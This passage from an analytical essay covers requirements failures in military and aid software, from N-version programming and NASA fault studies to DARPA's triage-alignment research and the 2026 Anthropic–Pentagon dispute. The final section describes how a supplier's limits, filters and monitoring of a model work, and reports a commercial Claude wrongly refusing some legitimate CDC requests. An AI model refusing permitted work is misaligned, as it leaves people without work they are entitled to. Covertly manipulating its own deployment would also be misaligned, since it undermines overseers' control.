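In several of these cases, someone outside the design team knew a fact the designers didn't. Malawi's agriculture ministry, for example, knew which maize seed it was giving out. A common explanation is that narrow teams build narrow assumptions into their systems. But "narrow" can mean that a team is small, that its members have similar backgrounds, or that none of them knows the field where people will use the system, and each problem has a different remedy. If none of them has seen a feeding centre, two hundred engineers from thirty countries may know less about how one works than a team of five that includes a nurse who has run one.

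### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

One way to guard against programming mistakes is to have several people write the same program separately, run all the versions together and use the output that most of them produce. Engineers call this N-version programming. It works well if the versions fail on different inputs, because two correct programs can then outvote a wrong one.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programmers working separately make the same mistakes. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The task, which came from an aerospace company, was a simplified anti-missile system that reads simulated radar echoes, checks fifteen conditions and decides whether to launch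 an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with one another. They accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests, then ran it on a million more. A program failed a test if any of its 241 results differed from those of a trusted "gold" version.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst failed on only 9,656 tests, under 1 percent of the total. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times.

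To judge whether that is a lot, we need to know how often it would happen by chance. If two programs each fail on 1 percent of inputs and their failures are independent, both fail on $0.01 \times 0.01$, or one input in 10,000. For any number of programs with failure rates $p_1, p_2, \dots, p_N$, the chances that none fails, that exactly one fails, and that more than one fails are

$$P_0 = \prod_i (1-p_i), \qquad P_1 = P_0 \sum_i \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}, \qquad P_{\text{more}} = 1 - P_0 - P_1$$

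If three programs each fail on 1 percent of inputs, independently of one another, then $P_{\text{more}} = 0.0003$, meaning that more than one program should fail on about three inputs in 10,000. For the failure rates of the 27 student programs, independence predicts about 127 such inputs in a million, and the actual number was roughly ten times that. Independence also predicts that three or more programs would fail together less than once in the whole experiment, but they did so 704 times.

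The students may have shared ways of thinking, but such coincidences can also arise when some inputs are harder for everybody. Suppose three programmers have only the task in common, and each program fails on 100 of 10,000 inputs. In the invented example below, all the failures occur within a set of hard inputs, and every program has the same chance of failing on each of those inputs, whether or not the others fail.

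| Number of hard inputs | Chance of failing on each | Both of two programs fail | Most of three programs fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (all equally hard) | 1% | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 10 | 28 |
| 200 | 50% | 50 | 100 |

In the last row, a vote among the three programs on a yes-or-no decision is wrong as often as a single program, so the work of the other two programmers does not make errors less frequent.

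Knight and Leveson's evidence suggests that programmers made the same mistakes more because some inputs were hard than because the programmers were similar. Those who already had degrees had taken them in subjects from mathematics to biology. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities. One Virginia program failed 323 tests, and one Irvine program failed all of those tests too. The most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as the others. The programmers gave surprisingly similar answers when the researchers asked which parts had been most difficult.

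The shared faults the researchers described came from gaps in subject knowledge. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give a different answer when the computer rounds. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. A specialist in numerical analysis might have caught the cosine error, though the experiment did not test this.

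The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degrees. Some supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that critics had described their work inaccurately. The two had never claimed that voting was useless, only that it might add less reliability than the theory predicted. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify assuming that versions fail independently when the software must almost never fail.

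The experiment also tested only verification, which is whether a program meets its specification. The researchers had cleared up the ambiguities that an earlier study found in the specification, and the gold version followed the same requirements as the students' programs. If those requirements had described the wrong kind of threat, all 28 programs could have given the same wrong answer, and the researchers would have recorded a success.

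### Four hundred engineers and a biased sample

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, studied a task closer to the poverty scoring in Togo and Jordan. They asked about 400 machine-learning engineers to write programs that predict people's mathematics test scores from the personal details on a job application. Most of the engineers did this as graded homework for a university training course, and 60 were freelancers. Each program then predicted the scores of 20,000 people whose real scores the researchers had.

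The researchers randomly divided the engineers into four groups. They also varied the rewards for good performance within each group.

| Training data | Help given | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Some kinds of people under-represented | None | Baseline for comparison |
| Representative | None | Less bias, and more hours of work |
| Same as the baseline group | A reminder that algorithms can be biased | Better accuracy, mostly from less scatter in the predictions, not less bias |
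| Same as the baseline group | The reminder and a short guide to correcting the data | Less bias from those who understood the guide, but most did not follow it and did worse than the reminder-only group |

The training data mattered most. About a third of the benefit of better data came from extra effort, because engineers with better data worked longer and responded more to the rewards. To measure bias directly, the researchers also gave the programs pairs of applicants who were identical except for sex. They found no evidence that women, minority engineers, or engineers who scored low on a psychological test of implicit bias wrote less biased programs.

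The researchers did find that engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar errors, most clearly among men. Averaging the predictions of a man and a woman therefore gave better results than averaging those of two men. The four-page conference summary does not give the size of this effect.

A formula shows how both findings can be true. Suppose the data push every engineer's predictions off by the same amount $b$, and each engineer adds further errors with variance $\sigma^2$. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the further errors of two engineers, the mean squared error of their average is

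$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2(1+\rho)}{2}$$

If all engineers share an error of $b = 6$ points and their further errors have a standard deviation of $\sigma = 10$ (both figures are invented), one engineer alone has a mean squared error of 136. Averaging two engineers' estimates reduces it to 111 if their further errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to 86 if those errors are uncorrelated. Adding more engineers can never bring it below 36, because all of them learned from the same data. A mixed team helps with the mistakes engineers make themselves, but removing the error they inherit requires better data or a successful correction.

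This large randomized trial is much better evidence about the role of engineers' backgrounds than an anecdote about an all-male team. But it tested just one prediction task, and only about 5 percent of the engineers were Black or Latino, too few to say much about them separately. The trial also did not vary how much the engineers knew about the people whose scores they were predicting.

### Faults traced back to requirements

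Most evidence about knowledge of the field comes from engineers who have traced faults back to their causes. Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, examined 87 errors in the software of the Voyager spacecraft and 122 in Galileo's. Testers had found them all before the software went into use, and each could have had serious or catastrophic effects. In about half, the software performed a function incorrectly, usually because developers had failed to recognize or understand a requirement.

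Lutz also looked at faults in how the software interacted with other parts of the spacecraft. These came overwhelmingly from poor communication between a development team and other people, often the systems engineers, and seldom from poor communication within the team. Developers often lacked documentation of how the hardware behaved. This complicates the idea that small teams are the problem, because dividing a project among more teams creates more boundaries where information can get lost.

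In *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, Lutz and Mikulski (2004) studied 463 problem reports from tests of the two Mars Exploration Rovers and nearly 200 critical reports from seven spacecraft in flight. Of the 218 test reports that led to a change in the flight software, 46 involved a missing or incomplete requirement, as did 11 of the 44 such reports from spacecraft in flight. Seven of those 11 involved unusual events nobody had planned for, such as a cloud of debris that temporarily blinded a spacecraft. In the other four, engineers needed new software to make up for failing hardware.

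Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), reviewed incidents in which industrial control systems went wrong. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) keeps the analysis from its 1995 edition. According to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, the primary cause was an inadequate specification in 44 percent of the 34 incidents, or 15 of them, changes made after the system was in service in 20 percent, and design and implementation in 15 percent. With so few cases, the share blamed on specifications could easily have been 30 or 60 percent in another set of incidents.

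Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, a broader NASA study, covers 55 incidents between 1962 and 2023, nearly all of them in aerospace. She judged that 40 percent involved missing code, including missing requirements, and that only 16 percent were traditional programming errors. One of her examples is the F-22 fighter's first overseas deployment in 2007, when the software failed at the international date line. She asks whether a requirement should have mentioned the line, or whether a test under realistic flying conditions would have been a better way to find the fault.

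These categories depend on judgement. Prokop counts the Patriot failure at Dhahran as a traditional programming error rather than missing code, but someone else could just as well say the requirements lacked a limit on running time.

### When failures are the only evidence

All these studies start with something that went wrong, or appeared to, so they cannot show how often a bad requirement leads to failure. Suppose 800 of 1,000 projects have a gap in their requirements, and 5 percent of the projects with a gap fail, as do 5 percent of those without one. That makes 40 failures with a gap and 10 without. An investigator who studies only the 50 failures will find a gap in 80 percent of them, even though the gaps did not affect the risk.

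Hindsight adds to the problem, because after almost any accident somebody can write the requirement that would have prevented it. Prokop classified an incident as missing code if adding some code could have averted it, and she acknowledges that it is much easier to know what to add afterwards. Testing also affects which faults remain to cause accidents. Testers who check a program against its specification tend to remove coding mistakes but miss those in the specification. Knight and Leveson similarly raised the possibility that shared faults were so common in their experiment because testing had already removed many of the others.

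Lutz's comparison of more and less dangerous faults is somewhat stronger evidence. Safety-related errors came more often from inadequate requirements, while other errors came more often from the design phase. Lutz and Mikulski also looked beyond accidents, including reports of software that worked correctly but surprised a tester. In one, a tester expected hardware to reject commands sent while it was switched off, but it carried them out when it restarted. They found 26 such test reports in which the same confusion could recur in flight. Their study still has no comparison group of requirements that caused no trouble.

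None of these studies recorded who was on the design teams in a way that allows the teams to be compared, and accident reports may not contain that information. Leveson found several spacecraft accident reports that blamed the software without investigating how people had developed it.

### Programs written by language models

N-version programming used to be expensive because three programs cost about three times as much as one. The Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that language models have greatly reduced this cost and that people have begun experimenting with generating many versions from one specification.

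Getting 27 programs cheaply from a single model may be more like hiring one programmer 27 times than hiring 27 programmers. Models from different companies may differ more, but their training material overlaps, so several could have learned the same common mistake. This is a reason to expect shared errors, but it does not show how frequent they are. Asking for versions in different programming languages would probably not help much. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) re-examined the faults in the 27 student programs, and Prokop quotes its conclusion that different languages would have no major impact.

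Developers can measure the problem as Knight and Leveson did, by running the versions on the same inputs and comparing the rate of joint failures with $P_{\text{more}}$. To do this, they need a trusted way to determine the right answers. Some engineers in the 1980s proposed to skip this step by treating agreement between two programs as proof that both were correct, and the same shortcut is tempting when one model writes a program and another reviews it. But if both models misread an aid agency's instructions in the same way, they will agree and both be wrong, just as the Minab reviewers could share an out-of-date record.

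### Military and aid software

Knight and Leveson's students worked on a simplified version of a military decision, and Prokop's incidents include military aircraft and missiles. None of the studies examined an aid programme or tested whether small teams do worse than large ones. In both experiments people worked alone and the researchers combined their results afterwards, but members of a real team can correct one another or talk one another into the same mistake.

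The findings on background probably apply best to household scoring, where an agency could average formulas from several analysts. That would reduce the analysts' own errors, but if the survey had missed the herders' camps, every formula would have the same gap. There is less reason to expect a benefit from varied programmers in a case like the Tornado's, because they would have produced the same wrong label if they had all accepted the same broad definition of an anti-radiation missile.

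Lack of field knowledge is the most plausible of the three explanations for the cases in earlier sections, although the studies that support it have no comparison group. But an American analyst had noticed the changes at the Minab school in 2019, and Patriot exercises had shown that Mode 4 worked badly. Those organizations already employed people who knew about these problems, so recruiting a more varied team would not by itself have gotten the information to whoever needed it. Lutz's interface faults match these failures more closely than either experiment does.

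An aid agency could test the claim directly. It could give the same brief and data to twenty small teams, add someone who has worked in the district to ten randomly chosen teams, and measure what the households selected by each team's formula consume. An army would find this harder because it has no equally simple way to check who was a fighter, and its most important errors may occur only in war.

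## Methods for recording intent and testing a system against it

A warning like the analyst's remark about the Minab school is useful only if it reaches someone who can change the system and knows which part of the design it affects. One way to arrange this is to write down each goal and assumption next to the requirement it supports. A philosopher has proposed that commanders sign detailed instructions beforehand for machines that will act out of contact. DARPA is trying to build systems that copy the judgement of a particular trusted person.

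### Tracing requirements and assumptions

Engineers trace a requirement by linking it to the goal it serves and the test that checks it. To catch hidden assumptions and later changes, the record also needs the conditions the requirement depends on, an owner, and an event that triggers a review. In Malawi, an entry could have read "farmers plant maize that takes 120 to 140 days to mature", owned by an agriculture ministry official and reviewed whenever the seed changed. The ministry's handouts of fast-maturing hybrid seed would then have prompted a review before the rains.

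Suppose an aid agency flies vaccine by drone to a clinic 40 km from its depot. The vaccine has to stay below 8°C. Packing and launch take 15 minutes, and the drone flies at 80 km/h through the air. With a headwind of $w$ km/h and a distance of $d$ km, the number of minutes from packing to landing is

$$t = 15 + \frac{60\,d}{80 - w}$$

In a headwind of 40 km/h, the trip to the clinic takes 75 minutes. The agency's entry might look like this.

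| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal | Children at the clinic get vaccine that still works |
| Requirement | The drone shall land the box at the clinic within 75 minutes of packing, and shall not take off if the forecast headwind is above 40 km/h |
| Assumptions | The box stays below 8°C for 90 minutes in air of up to 35°C. A nurse puts the vaccine in a refrigerator within 15 minutes of landing. The refrigerator works |
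| Test against the requirement | Twenty flights with a full box, some in strong headwinds, and a simulated forecast of 41 km/h, which must prevent take-off |
| Test against the goal | For a month, nurses record the vaccine's temperature as they put it away and the number of doses they give |
| Owner | The agency's vaccine officer, who can ground the drone |
| Review if | The air is hotter than 35°C, anyone plans a longer route or a different cargo, nurses report two warm boxes in a month, or the refrigerator fails |

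A contractor who sees the whole entry knows why the limit is 75 minutes, and might offer a better box instead of a faster drone. The entry also helps when the use changes. If the district asks for deliveries to a second clinic 50 km away, the drone may be able to fly there, but in the strongest permitted headwind the trip would take 90 minutes. The vaccine would start to get too warm just as the drone landed, and the flight log would still show a successful delivery. Because a longer route triggers a review, the vaccine officer hears of the plan beforehand and can lower the wind limit for that route to 30 km/h.

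Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, call this kind of change "intention creep". Their example is Maven, which began as a tool for analysing video. Its operators later used it for targeting, which a legal review of the original use might not cover. Assaad and Dorsey also write that developers of military AI have often sidelined testing to move faster. Teams that skip testing probably won't keep a trace either.

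### The 565 risk elements

A team that lists its assumptions without prompts will mostly write down the ones it already knows about. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021) offers a longer list to work from. Researchers at the Center for Naval Analyses, which does research for the US Navy, read almost 200 documents, from military doctrine to the publications of groups that want to ban autonomous weapons, and noted 4,641 concerns. After removing duplicates and anything outside the study's scope, they had 565 "risk elements" in 13 groups, such as command and control, the adequacy of testing, and the length of a mission.

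Each element is a question that a buyer can turn into a contract requirement. For example, "Can the system recognize a Red Cross or Red Crescent?" becomes "The system shall recognize a Red Cross or Red Crescent." The buyer then labels each requirement a threshold or an objective. Objectives are desirable but optional. If the system can't meet a threshold, the buyer must find more money, relax the requirement and accept the risk, or stop the project. The commander inherits any remaining risk and can use the same questions as a checklist before an operation. One question is whether the mission will last so long that the original risk assessment no longer holds. This question would have been useful at Dhahran if someone had told the crew the Patriot's limit.

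The list can also make vague terms testable. The Pentagon's ethical principles require AI to be "traceable", and Stumborg and colleagues suggest that a system could count as traceable if an engineer can answer yes to 53 of the questions. Suppliers generally don't get paid if they fail to meet a contractual requirement, so writing this test into contracts would give the principle some force.

The team shortened its list by dropping concerns that nobody could measure, test or act on. This makes sense for a contract but may remove the part of the commissioner's intent that was hardest to write down. The team also dropped concerns that autonomy does not introduce. The fault at Minab might have been left off for this reason, since an out-of-date target record can also mislead staff who plan every strike by hand. Even a yes answer can mean little, because a system that recognizes a clean red cross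 in a test may miss a faded one under dust.

The team didn't rank the elements, because an element's importance depends on the operation and can't be judged well by how often the documents mention it. For example, only two of the documents mentioned whether a machine could recognize an act of surrender. The team also didn't settle disagreements among the experts who reviewed the list. It recommended that the Pentagon settle them by keeping an official version of the list, most of it public.

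### Advance control directives

A missile defence system may have to fire too quickly for a person to intervene, and an uncrewed submarine may cruise uneventfully for so long that anyone watching stops paying attention. For such machines, *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes that a commander decide in advance what the machine may do and record it in an "advance control directive". The name comes from advance care directives, in which patients state what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves.

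The commander would first work through simulations with lawyers, engineers and experienced officers. They would slow down a fast system to examine each decision, and speed up a slow one to stay alert. The directive has nine suggested parts. Several resemble an ordinary specification, covering the machine's capabilities and weaknesses, the terrain and weather it can handle, the missions it may carry out, safety procedures, the recovery of damaged machines, and the records it must keep. Others set out the applicable law and the responsibilities of those involved, including the manufacturer. The remaining part, in which the commander states goals, values and how much risk is acceptable, is the closest to a record of intent.

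The legal purpose of a signed directive is to keep an identifiable person responsible for what the machine does. Devitt thinks this requires someone to direct the machine's activities and answer for its behaviour, and the directive would be evidence of that even if the commander was asleep when the machine acted. The commander must be properly informed before signing, because Devitt argues that someone who was told only part of the truth cannot bear full responsibility, just as a patient who agrees to treatment on misleading information has not really consented. She also makes moral responsibility depend on what a person could reasonably have foreseen. If the machine does something nobody could have foreseen, the directive does not cover it, and by her test the commander may not be to blame.

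The main objection is that a directive has the same limits as any other written instruction. Devitt herself provides much of the evidence for this. In the Falklands War, a detailed phased plan nearly led to disaster for British forces at Goose Green. In medicine, she reports ample evidence that advance care directives have not been linked to the outcomes that matter, partly because decisions near the end of life change rapidly with the patient's condition. She replies that a machine, unlike a patient, cannot change its mind, and that its designers can confine it to a few functions that people can plan for.

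Confining the machine should help, but perfect obedience has a drawback. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), a study of AI in care planning, notes that people who decide for a patient often reinterpret or override the patient's stated wishes under stress or conflict. Doing so can betray the patient, but it can also protect her from an instruction that no longer fits. A machine that follows its directive to the letter will avoid that betrayal, but it will also carry out the outdated instruction.

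A directive also depends on the machine correctly recognizing its situation. Devitt imagines a sensor that reports a truck with 95 percent confidence when the enemy has set out cardboard wheels to fool it. Similarly, a directive that let a Patriot battery fire at anti-radiation missiles would have permitted the shot at ZG710, because the battery mistook the aircraft for one. Planning the directive might have helped more than the document itself, if the simulations had included friendly aircraft following the return procedures.

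In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) favour telling a machine less about how to act and more about why. They start from mission command, a practice with roots in the Prussian army, in which the commander explains the purpose of an operation and the result it should achieve, and subordinates work out how. They object to the popular phrase "meaningful human control" because they think it assumes machines with little autonomy and people who manage every step. In the Australian doctrine they use, command consists of responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership, while control is narrower and concerns how subordinates carry out orders. So a person might command a machine without controlling each of its actions.

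Stating an order's purpose comes closer to the problem of intent than listing permitted actions does, because a subordinate who knows the purpose can adapt when the plan fails. But a lieutenant ordered to take a bridge so that a convoy can cross already knows not to demolish it. Someone would have to give a machine that knowledge and then test whether it had it. Mission command also relies on mutual trust and shared understanding, and Hepworth and colleagues answer "Yes and No" to whether machines can meet several of its principles. They illustrate their proposal with an imagined operation, so it remains an argument about what command could mean.

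### In the Moment

Even when the goal is clear, two good officers may choose differently. DARPA (2022) launched its In the Moment programme for such decisions, beginning with battlefield triage, in which a medic with too many casualties chooses whom to treat first. A system could follow every written rule and still choose in a way that the medic it replaces never would. The programme is meant to detect and reduce that difference.

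With no correct answer to test against, the researchers compare the machine with a person. They begin with attributes, tendencies such as risk aversion that distinguish one decision-maker from another. In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, a 2024 paper on triage, each scenario has some background, a question, and possible answers labelled as high or low on an attribute. Most scenarios test only one attribute. The pattern of a person's answers then becomes a target for a language model to match.

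*ALIGN* (2025) gives the example of a thief with worse injuries than the person who tried to stop the theft. The unadjusted model treated the thief first because of the injuries. When the researchers instructed it to give weight to moral desert, meaning how much a patient deserves help, it treated the other person first.

In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues report tests with four attributes of medics. "Merit focus" is how much a medic considers whether patients are to blame for the situation, and "affiliation focus" is how much a medic favours patients from the medic's own unit. The other two are how much medics protect themselves, and whether they search for more casualties or stay with the ones they have.

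A system can match an attribute without matching the decisions. Suppose that a medic puts the victim before the attacker in six of ten scenarios. System A also does so in six, but only two of them are the same ones, so it agrees with the medic in just two scenarios out of ten. System B does so in four, all of which are among the medic's six, so it agrees in eight. A has exactly the medic's score for merit focus, but B would be much the better stand-in. (These figures are invented.)

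For the trust experiment, McVay and colleagues recruited combat medics, nurses and other medical staff from the US military and analysed data from 64 of them. Each person saw decisions by an AI whose attributes were close to their own, one whose attributes were far from their own, and an unadjusted baseline, and rated how much they trusted each. Closer alignment correlated modestly with more trust, at 0.22 when the systems were aligned on one attribute and 0.23 when they were aligned on several. A correlation of 0.22 means that alignment accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in trust.

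The effect on delegation looks larger. Those who delegated chose the aligned system over the baseline in 85 percent of forced choices. This is good evidence that they preferred one machine to the other, but it doesn't show that they would have delegated decisions about real patients when they could have decided for themselves.

*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot with 263 civilians who had no training in triage. When the AI made the same choice as the participant, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great. If half the participants would otherwise have given a high rating, about 65 percent would do so after an agreement. Leaving out the AI's explanation seemed to lower trust, but that result could easily be chance ($p = 0.10$). Explanations helped most when the participant already agreed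 with the AI. The participants had little basis for judging triage decisions, so the pilot suggests that agreement can raise trust whether or not the AI's decisions are good.

Britain's defence laboratory, Dstl, ran trials using DARPA's methods at Colchester and Brize Norton in October 2025. Participants first answered questions at a desk and then treated simulated casualties in virtual reality. They also reviewed the choices of a "medic" and decided whether they would delegate to that person, learning only afterwards that it was an AI. Concealing this separates the effect of shared priorities from that of any general dislike of machines, though a medic in the field would presumably know they were delegating to an AI. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026, gave no results.

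The American researchers also found that the desk questions predicted whom people treated first and whom they evacuated in virtual reality, but they gave no figures for how well. Kitware, which builds some of the systems, says in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* that a second phase of the programme began in April 2025. This phase extends the work to cybersecurity and aims at AI that makes decisions with no person involved. Two Kitware employees are among the researchers who reported the trust results, so it would be useful for an independent group to test those results again before anyone relies on them.

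### Matching a medic and matching an army

Even a system that copied the medic perfectly could depart from the intent of the army that commissioned it. If the army wants medics to treat the worst injuries first, whoever the patient is, a medic who favours her own unit is already departing from that intent, and the system would do the same wherever the army installed it. In *ALIGN*'s example, the unadjusted model prioritised patients by severity and the aligned model did not, so under that rule, better alignment would have moved the system further from the army's intent.

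The army might instead decide that no rule is adequate and that it wants the judgement of a medic it trusts. A system that matched her choices would then come close to matching the army's intent, at least for the kinds of decision the researchers tested. But choosing her over an equally experienced colleague with different priorities affects who gets treated, so the army would be setting policy even if it called the choice a technical setting.

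The medic may not want a system that copies her judgment. In interviews about allocating kidneys, reported in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), some participants worried about their own biases, such as valuing patients with dependants because they were parents themselves. They imagined an AI taking a more objective view than they did.

A system can also match a person's choices for the wrong reasons. A medic may treat men from her unit first because she knows their medical histories, and a system that records this as loyalty will go on favouring the unit when she doesn't know their histories. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), an online study of everyday dilemmas, separated matching decisions from matching reasons by giving each participant three tailored advisers. One matched the participant's decisions and reasons, one matched only the decisions,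 and one matched only the reasons.

Shared priorities are not enough if the system misreads a wound. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that the case for delegating to an agent depends on its values, the accuracy of its beliefs and the actions open to it. Delegating every problem, whatever it is, would require near-perfect alignment and complete trust in the agent's beliefs. The triage experiments measured trust and preference, not how many patients would have lived, and high trust can be misplaced, as it was among the Patriot crews.

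### Cost, evidence and what remains

| Method | Main cost | Evidence of benefit | What it would still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing | Staff time to write entries and keep them current | Experts reviewed the 565 elements, but nobody has compared projects with and without them | Assumptions nobody thinks of, and warnings that never reach the owner |
| Advance control directives | Many hours of simulation for commanders and experts | None from military use, and discouraging results for the medical model | Situations outside the plan, and wrong labels inside it |
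| In the Moment | Years of research, new attributes for each field and an assessment of each person copied | A modest link with trust and a clear preference over an unadjusted system | Anything without an attribute, errors of fact, and a chosen expert whose priorities differ from the commissioner's |

Tracing is the best candidate for an early trial, because a small agency could write the drone's entry in a day or two, whereas Stumborg and colleagues found that building a full list from scratch took a lot of time and labour. Tracing would also suit most of the earlier cases, in which somebody knew the missing fact. Directives make sense mainly for machines that people can't supervise, and even then each permission would need a trace of the assumptions behind it. Copying an expert is worth considering only where the commissioner has decided to leave the matter to expert judgement.

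All three methods record the wishes of people inside the organization. The nurse who opens a warm box, or the parents of a child who falls ill after a vaccination, may learn that the drone is failing weeks before the vaccine officer does. The agency can include the nurse in the entry by giving her a telephone number to call and the right to start a review, which costs very little.

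## Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026, and who decides what a model may be used for

The methods in the previous section help a designer find out what a commissioner wants, but a designer who knows may still refuse. In the winter of 2025–26 the Pentagon told Anthropic, the maker of Claude, that it wanted to use Claude for anything the law allows. Anthropic would not agree to mass surveillance of Americans or to lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines choose and attack targets by themselves.

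### From the contract to the ban

Most of the public record comes from the lawsuits that followed. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out facts that the two sides mostly did not dispute. Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms, and in July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for military work allowed more than the public one, including offensive cyber operations by January 2026, but it had always prohibited the two disputed uses. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance with those limits in place, after 18 months of vetting.

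In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every department contract for AI.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The threats implied both that Claude was a danger to the military and that the military could not do without it. Amodei refused in public on 26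 February.

The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave those that depended on it, like the Pentagon, six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March, relying on a four-page risk assessment by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

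### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. The law in her case concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system, and she found no concrete reason to expect that from Anthropic. She concluded that the government had punished the company for criticizing it in public, which violated the First Amendment. The government's lawyers conceded that no law supported Hegseth's ban on contractors doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Lin also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

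The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, heard the other case, which was brought under a 2018 law on supply chain security. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the military's access to AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

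On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it from doing national security work, according to the Associated Press's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority rejected Anthropic's argument that this law also requires malice. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov after delivery. The majority relied on the company's role in training the model, its theoretical ability to send updates, and occasions when Claude had refused government requests.

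The evidence in California seems to weaken the argument about updates. Anthropic stated there that an update to Claude is an entirely new model, which the Pentagon and cloud companies test before anyone uses it, and the government did not rebut this. A manipulated version would have to get past those tests.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, but based this on only three major cases since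 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

Until the full court acts, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and barring it from defence work, although Lin's ruling against the other designation also stands. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", in an interview that Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces. The Pentagon had used Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, reportedly inside Maven.

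### Where a supplier can place a limit

A supplier can limit how its model is used by writing terms into the contract, training the model, building software around it, or employing people to monitor customers' use. The table describes which of these arrangements the District Court recorded for Claude Gov. The technical facts come from Anthropic's own declarations, which the government did not rebut.

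| Limit | Who can see it | Who can change it | Who would discover that it had failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Both parties | Both parties, by agreement | The military. Anthropic cannot see what users ask |
| Model training | Nobody directly; testers see only how the model behaves | Anthropic, by training a new model that the Pentagon must approve | Testers, or a user whose request the model wrongly refuses or accepts |
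| Software filter | Whoever runs the software | Whoever runs the software | Someone who reads its records. On Claude Gov it scores the risk of each request but cannot block any, and Anthropic cannot see the scores |
| Staff who monitor use | Users, if someone tells them | Whoever employs the staff | The staff, if they can see the requests. Anthropic's cannot |

Anthropic's two prohibitions appeared only in the first row. The company had no technical means of stopping the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance, and would probably have learned of such use from a leak. The prohibitions depended on officials keeping their word. That still offers some protection, because government lawyers read contracts and many officials obey them.

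A limit trained into the model works differently, because it can stop a user who has broken no agreement. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which was trained for the general public and refused some of the agency's unusual but legitimate requests. Nothing in the court record suggests that Anthropic meant to obstruct the agency, and the company worked with the government to fix the problem.

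Testing can miss such refusals if they are rare. If a model wrongly refuses a fraction $p$ of requests, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen test requests reveal no refusal is

$$(1-p)^n$$

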